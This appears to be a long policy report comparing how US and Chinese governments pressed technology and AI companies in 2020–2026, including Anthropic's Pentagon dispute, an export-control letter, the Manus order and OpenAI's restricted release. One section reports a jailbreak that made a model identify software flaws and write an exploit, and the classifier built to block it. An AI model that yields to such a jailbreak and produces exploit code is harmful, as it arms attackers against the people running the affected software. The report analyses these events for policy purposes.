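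The only brief supporting the government came on behalf of Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. The day after Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A month later Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the D.C. Circuit's ruling because the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Hardly anyone, including Anthropic and Lin, disputes that point, but they disagree over whether the government may do more than buy elsewhere.

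Technology companies saw the ruling as a threat to every contractor. Burke Kappler wrote for the trade association CCIA, which had joined a brief on Anthropic's side, that the court had turned a protection against foreign spying into a potential means of coercion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also warned that transparent licence terms would now look like hostile acts. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the supply-chain-risk label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments.

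On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's ruling and gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

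The court had not answered by 20 November and seems not to have ruled by early December. The chances of a rehearing look better than usual. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive, and thought a rehearing likely. The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, has kept the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction on hold while waiting for the D.C. Circuit.

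### What refusal cost and what Anthropic kept

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts, and contractors may not use Claude in work for the department. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, much less than the company feared losing from other customers. It told Lin that a full ban would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

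These figures come from Anthropic's own staff. In September the company still estimated the damage at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, because by then her injunction had blocked most of the penalties. The growth is also a poor guide to what Hegseth's ban on all trade with military contractors would have done to Anthropic, which rents its computing from companies such as Amazon and Google that also sell to the Pentagon.

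Anthropic kept both restrictions, along with its business with private customers and its right to work for other federal agencies. Officials still wanted its products. In April, White House staff discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities, and news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting a new Anthropic model while the department's chief information officer was removing the old ones.

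### How rival labs answered

On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI terms close to those it was punishing Anthropic for wanting. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because OpenAI had just taken his customer, disputed Altman's account in an internal memo that The Information published. He called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of the messaging about them lies.

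The difference may lie in who decides what a clause means. A promise that the Pentagon will follow the law on surveillance lets the Pentagon interpret that law, whereas Anthropic wanted a separate prohibition that would apply even if the law allowed the use. Neither court ruled on OpenAI's contract, so neither settled whose description was right.

xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. The court record contains less about the other labs than one might expect. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had "never raised" such concerns, a remark that Anthropic's head of policy reported and the government did not dispute. He had every reason to say so in a negotiation, whether or not it was true. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic, but in a personal capacity, and no rival lab joined the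 case itself.

### How much one case can prove

An American lab can publicly refuse a demand from the military and stay in business. Seventeen days after Anthropic sued, a judge blocked most of the penalties, and outsiders could read the emails, the memo and the reasons. No comparable refusal by a Chinese lab is on record.

Refusing, though, is now riskier than it looked in January. Any agency head can use section 4713, so if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next lab to insist on a restriction could be excluded from far more of the government than the Pentagon, on much the same reasoning. The court's deference to officials on national security would leave that lab with few good arguments. Lawyers will have to warn labs of this before they sign anything, and some labs may then drop a restriction without anyone outside finding out.

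Anthropic was also an unusual test case. It had large private revenues, enough money for two lawsuits at once, and a founding purpose that it said the demand would erode. A smaller lab that depended on defence contracts might have given in before the deadline, leaving the courts nothing to rule on. The case therefore can't show how often labs refuse such demands or how many could afford to.

The dispute also did not test the strongest kind of demand. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove contract terms and stopped buying when Anthropic refused. It did not order Anthropic to hand over model weights or retrain Claude, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

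## Published orders and penalties against technology companies

The Pentagon dispute produced sworn evidence and judges' explanations of their rulings. Most government actions against technology companies leave less documentation, usually an announcement, a company statement and sometimes a leaked letter. These records establish dates, sums and legal grounds fairly well, and show how much each government felt it had to explain.

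China's best-documented cases before 2026 involve payments, online shopping and ride-hailing. They are relevant to AI because Alibaba runs one of the country's main AI labs, and its payments affiliate, Ant Group, now trains large models.

### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise about $34 billion, more than any company had raised in a listing. On 24 October Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and criticising financial regulators. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives to a "regulatory interview". The same day, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. The next day, the Shanghai exchange suspended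 the listing because the interview and the rule changes might mean Ant no longer met the listing conditions. Ant then halted the Hong Kong sale.

The exchange's reason had some basis, because Ant kept only about 2% of the loans it arranged on its own books and the draft rules therefore threatened its most profitable business. But the securities regulator had approved the listing less than two weeks earlier, knowing how Ant lent money. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had personally decided to stop the sale. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries RMB 7.1 billion (about $985 million) for breaking consumer protection, anti-money-laundering and other rules.

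The market regulator explained its case against Alibaba at much greater length. It opened an investigation on 24 December 2020 and on 10 April 2021 fined the company RMB 18.2 billion (about $2.8 billion) under the Anti-Monopoly Law. It found that Alibaba had forced merchants to choose between its shopping sites and those of its rivals. The law allowed a fine of up to 10% of the previous year's sales, and the regulator chose 4% of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019. Alibaba did not use its right to ask for reconsideration or go to court, and publicly accepted the penalty "with sincerity".

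Didi, the ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested delaying the listing. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined it RMB 8.03 billion (about $1.2 billion) under China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, and fined its chairman and its president RMB 1 million each. App stores could not offer the app to new users again until January 2023.

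The CAC listed 16 violations, including the illegal collection of face recognition data and of clipboard contents from users' phones. It also said that Didi had handled data in ways that seriously affected national security and had refused explicit demands from regulators while pretending to comply. It gave no details of either accusation, citing national security. None of these published penalties comes closer to punishing refusal, but outsiders can't tell whether Didi resisted a reasonable rule or an arbitrary request because they don't know what the CAC had demanded. Nobody is known to have sued the CAC, but shareholders sued Didi in New York for allegedly hiding the regulator's warnings from them, and that case produced more evidence.

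### Alibaba Cloud and the software flaw

On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud computing business privately reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free program that computers all over the world use to keep records. The flaw let an attacker take control of a machine by getting it to record a short line of text. Security researchers normally reported flaws this way, to the people who could fix them.

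China's industry ministry learned of the flaw on 9 December from someone other than Alibaba Cloud. On 22 December a Chinese business newspaper reported that the ministry had suspended the company for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, because it had not reported the flaw promptly. The ministry would then reconsider, based on what the company had corrected. Alibaba Cloud said it had not recognised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

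The legal basis for the suspension was weaker than this apology suggests. The two-day reporting duty, then less than four months old, covers flaws in a company's own products, and Log4j belonged to Apache. The ministry could have answered that Alibaba's cloud products contained Log4j, but the company never forced it to make that argument. Alibaba Cloud paid no fine and probably lost little revenue, but the suspension signaled to every Chinese security team that the ministry expected to hear about serious flaws early. An AI lab whose model finds a flaw in foreign software would have to consider that expectation as well as the text of the rule.

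### Manus before the order

Manus originated in China but was legally a Singaporean company. An analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by the legal directory Chambers, traces its history. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 built the early version, and founder Xiao Hong still held 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company had existed since about 2023. Manus launched its AI agent in March 2025, raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore in mid-2025. By December it had 105 employees and reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

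On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports estimated at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export control, technology exports, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers.

In March the planning commission summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited by the Financial Times (Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026)). They could still travel within China (The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving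 country amid Meta deal review*).

The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. Whether it was guidance or a ban may have made little practical difference to two founders who needed the commission's goodwill. The distinction matters legally because a formal ban would be a decision that a lawyer could ask to see.

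### The Manus order and its aftermath

On 27 April the commission's security review office prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus project" and told the parties to withdraw the transaction. *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, adds only that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations".

The office had to treat an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as foreign investment in China. Chambers reconstructs the likely argument. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", and the review rules cover deals that give a foreigner control over key technologies. Officials may have relied on the word "project" to look past the Singapore company to the technology, the team and the early work in Beijing. This argument is plausible, but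 it leaves founders without a clear limit. If research done in Beijing three years earlier is enough, the rules could cover most start-ups with Chinese founders, wherever they are registered.

Lawyers had also suspected that the ban rested on the technology export catalogue. Chambers casts doubt on this, because the catalogue's entry on AI interfaces covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and the languages of China's minorities. The commerce ministry named export rules as something to assess, but no agency has announced finding a breach.

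Zhou explains that the review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, and that officials can extend the last. The order came 109 calendar days after the commerce ministry's announcement, which fits within those limits, although the formal review's start date is not public.

Neither company could ask for reconsideration or sue, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. Chambers argues that the process is less harsh than this suggests, because the parties may consult officials before filing, answer questions, change the deal or accept conditions. On this view, a prohibition usually means that such talks have failed. The Manus order does not indicate whether officials offered the companies any of these options.

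American law also bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a foreign takeover. But in 2014, after President Obama had ordered the Chinese-owned company Ralls to sell four wind farm projects, the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. No Chinese court has given Manus or Meta a similar right.

Meta complied anyway, and by 12 June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete some data from the period of the deal, though users could back up and restore that data. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, called this a rare unwinding of a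 high-profile deal. The unwinding can hardly have been complete, because engineers can't forget what they learned while working inside another company.

The formal penalties do little to explain why Meta complied. Zhou mentions only further regulatory consequences, such as credit-related sanctions, for a company that ignores a decision. The founders' situation probably mattered more. Meta was also exposed itself, because Chinese advertisers brought it more than $18 billion in revenue in 2024 even though China blocks Facebook.

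Officials left it to others to explain the decision. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, argued that the decision did not prohibit AI companies from going abroad. The Chambers analysis, which is sympathetic to the ban, interprets it as protection for Chinese industry and a warning to founders who build a product with Chinese engineers and then sell it to a large American company. Anxious founders will find that warning easier to believe than Yuyuan Tantian's reassurance, because the order itself contains no limits.

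### The June letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Three days later the Commerce Department sent its is-informed letter, which required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

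Officials acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that made Fable identify software flaws and in one case write code to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had triggered the export controls (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

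Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specifics. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order cut foreigners off from an ability they could get from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them.

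The government's best argument is that it could not be sure of this on 12 June. The warning came from a company with a stake in Anthropic's success, the models had been out for three days, and according to Sacks a private request had already failed. An official who thought the jailbreak might be the first of several had reason to act quickly. That reasoning supports a short suspension of Fable better than a ban on foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

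### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein writes that no government had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. A former State Department legal adviser, writing for Just Security, called the breadth of the June order unprecedented because earlier letters had typically concerned specific buyers in China.

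Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers quickly found problems with it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in Harvard Law Review, focuses mainly on a mismatch between the rule Commerce cited and the order it gave. The rule concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadian programmers. Commerce did not explain what military intelligence use it feared. It also cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which fits the order better.

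The harder question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.
2. In 2016 Commerce explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that merely having potential access to it is not enough.
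3. A Fable user sees answers and never sees the weights, the design or the source code.
4. So ordinary use is probably not a release, and Commerce would then have had no power over foreigners using the model in America.

Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese labs doing this. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as an export of this kind. That comparison may understate the government's case, because distillation happens on a large scale. Even so, distillation would justify limits on customers who send millions of questions, and a lab can usually identify them without checking their nationality.

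Rozenshtein describes another argument Commerce could make. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop controlled items, some of which are tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer could therefore count as technology if it were dangerous enough. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

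Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)) and argued that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some sanctions. The government withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling seems to have followed.

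### How the controls ended

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune (2026)). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, ending the order after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks it over 99% of the time, but admits that it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, tied the withdrawal to commitments by Anthropic, including one to proactively detect and address security risks, the German broadcaster DW reported. Anthropic itself listed more commitments. It promised officials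 early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, including the safeguards on them. It also promised prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, its threat reports before publication, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" share of computing power for government testing and research.

Much of this resembles what Anthropic was already doing. It had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had helped with the executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary reviews. But it made the new promises while the government controlled its most valuable product, so for Anthropic, at least, the reviews were no longer voluntary in the ordinary sense. It also had another reason to settle besides getting Fable back. It had recently filed for a stock market listing, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that investors would worry about a company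 whose models the government could turn off at will.

Critics objected more to the method than to the aim. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained that the White House had chosen a voluntary framework, then ten days later used the fastest and least accountable power available to it. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety efforts. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argued that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, and that Washington would do better to regulate it at home.

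Rozenshtein complained that the letter set no standard that another lab could follow. Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The letter gave officials this power without either safeguard.

It remains unclear whether favouritism influenced the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other labs' models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. But Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, which it probably would not have done if the administration had been set on ruining the company. The record is consistent with officials being genuinely worried about safety and giving little benefit of the doubt to a company they already distrusted.

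### TikTok under two governments

ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, had to comply with published rules in both countries at once. In August 2020 President Trump signed one order banning transactions with the company and another requiring it to sell TikTok's American business. Judges blocked the ban that autumn, and President Biden revoked it in 2021. Two weeks after the order to sell, China added recommendation algorithms to its technology export catalogue, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

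In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. TikTok sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit, then lost again in the Supreme Court two days before the deadline. The Supreme Court cited the app's roughly 170 million American users.

The app was offline for less than a day. Trump returned to office on 20 January and repeatedly postponed enforcement, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days. The Associated Press reported that a sale was close in April 2025 when Trump announced new tariffs on China, and that ByteDance then told the White House that Beijing would not approve the deal until the two governments had negotiated over trade. In September, after talks in Madrid, a deputy head of the CAC said the two sides had agreed to license the algorithm and that China would review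 the technology export under its own law.

The joint venture opened in January 2026. American investors hold a majority, ByteDance kept 19.9%, and the venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Washington got American control, and Beijing kept ByteDance from selling the algorithm outright. ByteDance sued the American government several times and won some early rulings. It is not known to have challenged the Chinese rules, which also prevented a clean sale.

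### How the orders compare

| Case | Speed | Published reason | Appeal | Who sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2020 | One day after the interview | Ant might no longer meet the listing conditions | Unclear | Nobody known |
| Alibaba, 2021 | 107 days from investigation to fine | Detailed findings | Reconsideration or court | Nobody |
| Didi, 2021–22 | Review two days after listing; fine a year later | Detailed on privacy, withheld on security | In theory, against the fine | Shareholders sued Didi |
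| Alibaba Cloud, 2021 | Four weeks after it told Apache | Late report of a flaw | None known | Nobody known |
| Manus, 2026 | 109 days from first announcement | None | None | Nobody known |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Three days after release, with immediate effect | National security, without details | Licence application; narrow court review | A customer |
| TikTok, 2024 law | Nearly nine months' notice | Committee report and court judgments | Full court review | TikTok and ByteDance |

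Neither country is consistently faster. The Shanghai exchange halted Ant's listing a day after the interview, and the CAC opened its review of Didi two days after the company listed, about as quickly as Commerce acted in June. But Beijing spent more than three months on each of the Alibaba and Manus cases. How fully officials explain a decision depends more on the kind of power they use than on the country. China's antitrust decision against Alibaba is as detailed as many Western ones, while officials in both capitals said very little when they invoked national security. TikTok is the exception because Congress had to pass a law that then had to be defended in court.

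The countries differ most in how companies responded. In the Chinese cases, no company is known to have challenged the government, even where the law allowed it. Alibaba had a right to sue over its $2.8 billion fine but thanked the regulator instead. Didi, Ant and Alibaba Cloud also accepted their penalties. Alibaba may have agreed with the finding against it, but it would be odd if no company of this size had ever thought it had a case.

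Anthropic did not sue over the June letter either, although it was already suing the Pentagon and had called the order a misunderstanding. It had little chance of a quick win under export law. Negotiation brought its models back in 18 days, while its case against the Pentagon took more than five months to reach a final ruling in the lower court. The right to sue did not help Anthropic directly in June, but it allowed a customer with far less to lose to challenge the order in court.

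### What companies do before an order

According to Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic privately to fix or withdraw Fable. If the company had agreed, there would have been no letter, and users might have seen only a maintenance notice. Officials may have made the same request to other labs that complied. Tech Policy Press observed that even after the order, almost everything in the public record was secondhand, and much of it came from parties with something at stake.

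The Chinese review rules hide compliance in a similar way, because parties may withdraw a deal during review, leaving the review office nothing to prohibit. Zhou thinks the Manus decision was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under the 2021 measures. Published bans are a poor measure of how many buyers gave up after talking with the commission, or how many founders stopped looking for an American buyer after April.

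Published orders also don't include concessions that companies make after a penalty. In September 2021, five months after its fine, Alibaba promised to spend RMB 100 billion (about $15.5 billion), more than five times the fine, on "common prosperity", Xi's campaign to reduce inequality. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. Ant presented the change as its own decision, and no regulator has published an order requiring it.

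## Press reports of informal pressure on AI labs

When officials press a company without issuing an order, outsiders mostly learn of it from insiders who talk to reporters, usually anonymously. In 2025 and 2026, journalists reported such pressure on AI labs in China and the United States. OpenAI confirmed the most important American case, but no Chinese lab is known to have confirmed any of the Chinese cases.

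### Permission to travel

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. People whose work the government considers strategically important now needed official approval to go abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributes this to anonymous sources familiar with the matter.

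Other outlets repeated Bloomberg's report of the travel curbs without adding sources, so the wide coverage does not independently confirm it. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. The Australian Computer Society noted that Bloomberg's sources had not specified how widely the curbs applied or which jobs they covered.

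China's travel controls on AI staff seem to have tightened in steps. In March 2025 Beijing reportedly "advised" AI executives against travelling to the United States, for fear of data leaks, stolen technology and poached staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some of them needed permission for any travel abroad. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to some of their families.

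The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for a short trip, according to 黃's summary of the September report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Two sources told Bloomberg that agencies had already informed several specialists of the requirement, and the government plans to add more people to the list over time, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The measure is not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the relatives of everyone whose own travel is restricted.

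Beijing previously applied such controls mainly to managers of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. Extending them to families makes them much stronger, because an engineer who gets permission to attend a conference in Singapore is less likely to stay there if the children need separate permission to follow. That is probably the purpose, although no official has explained it.

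Neither lab is known to have objected. The agencies reportedly dealt with individual employees, so the labs seem to have had nothing to sign or contest. Bloomberg suggested that young engineers might respond by deciding early in their careers whether to stay in sensitive work in their home country or move abroad.

Some kind of approval system very likely exists. The reported travel limits on the Manus founders are similar, and the new exit rules, which took effect two weeks before Bloomberg's second report, would give officials a legal basis for refusing permission. The number of people the system covers is much less certain. The sources' descriptions would fit either a few dozen restricted founders or several thousand restricted engineers.

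### Guidance on chips

Washington and Beijing have both put pressure on Chinese labs over Nvidia chips. American export rules keep the best chips out of China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a version Nvidia made to comply with those rules. Beijing then began to discourage Chinese companies from buying even the versions Washington allowed.

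On 31 July 2025 the CAC publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in another of these chips, the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a newer Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The CAC published neither instruction. The nearest thing to confirmation was a comment by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told reporters he was disappointed.

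The companies quietly resisted the guidance, hoping it would soften. In early September 2025 Reuters cited four people with knowledge of purchasing discussions, who said that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia chips and were seeking reassurance that their H20 orders were going through. The guidance did soften somewhat, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of imports of the more powerful H200 for a few large internet companies. Approving imports company by company gave officials more leverage than a general ban, because each buyer then had something to lose.

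The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips after its R1 model made it famous that January. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the lab could not complete a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei's for running the finished model, and released its next model later than planned.

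This is the closest case on record to a Chinese lab declining what officials wanted, and the stated reason was technical. The account is anonymous but plausible, since training a large model strains chips and their software far more than running one. But a lab that preferred Nvidia would also have had a strong reason to report that Huawei's chips did not work, since telling officials that an attempt failed is much safer than refusing them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a report is true.

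The Decoder puts Chinese chip makers' market share at 41%, but that figure does not show how much the CAC's guidance mattered, because American controls would have pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers even without it.

### The CAC and the queries sent to Claude

The next reported case began on 10 September 2026, when Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of relaying their own customers' questions to Claude and collecting the answers, which a lab can use for distillation. The report described about 190 million exchanges between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million of them to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot, and more than 12 million within 14 days in July to DeepSeek. In one ten-day period it counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot, spread over 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

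Anthropic alleged that the labs did not tell their users. A Chinese police officer who asked a Chinese chatbot a question might therefore have sent it to an American company without knowing.

On 22 September The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating. Jing Yang, one of the reporters, said that the CAC had summoned all seven labs but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) adds that neither company had commented and that the CAC had not decided on a penalty. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff, according to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. They reportedly feared that military, police and company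 data had reached the Americans.

This case looks more like ordinary regulation than the travel and chip cases do. Chinese public services are not allowed to build on American models, and any regulator would want to know whether citizens' questions had leaked abroad. But the choice of targets raises a doubt, because Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic and was not the focus. Yang's explanation may fully account for this. Without a published decision, though, outsiders cannot rule out that officials focused on two start-ups because they were easier to press than one of the country's largest companies.

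Anthropic was not a neutral source, since it competes with the labs it accused and has an interest in tighter restrictions on them. But it was describing traffic on its own systems, and the CAC evidently thought the claims worth checking. In public, Beijing took a harder line towards Washington. On 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, possibly with their government's knowledge. The next day a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, urged the United States to stop making false accusations. The two positions are compatible, since Mao was defending how Chinese labs had made progress and the CAC was worried about where Chinese data had gone.

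### The request to OpenAI

Officials in Washington made their best-documented request in June 2026. OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer.

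The Information first reported that Altman told staff on Wednesday 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. It cited two people familiar with the staff meeting and quoted a memo from the next day, in which Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A source told Axios that the request came from two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

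Altman also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Wednesday. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that Lutnick warned OpenAI not to proceed without the agreement of more agencies, even though the company had already shared its plans with senior officials. The source who spoke to Axios gave a milder account, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Lutnick did not need to threaten OpenAI, because twelve days earlier his department had sent the letter that took Anthropic's best models offline.

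Neither OpenAI nor the White House at first confirmed that the government had asked the company to limit its next model release. OpenAI declined to comment to CNN, and a White House official spoke only of collaborating with labs on "shared approaches", according to the CNN report reprinted in Egypt Independent as *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI announced the model and confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. The company objected to this kind of access process becoming the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer networks. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the fastest route to a wide release in the following weeks. About 20 companies got access at launch.

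OpenAI's public post was milder than Altman's memo, though the two were written within two days of each other. In the post, OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean simple notification. In the memo, Altman said the government was approving them. The memo is probably the better guide to what happened, because Altman was explaining an unwelcome delay to his own staff, while OpenAI had to reassure customers, investors and officials in the post. But explaining the delay also gave Altman a reason to stress the government's part in it.

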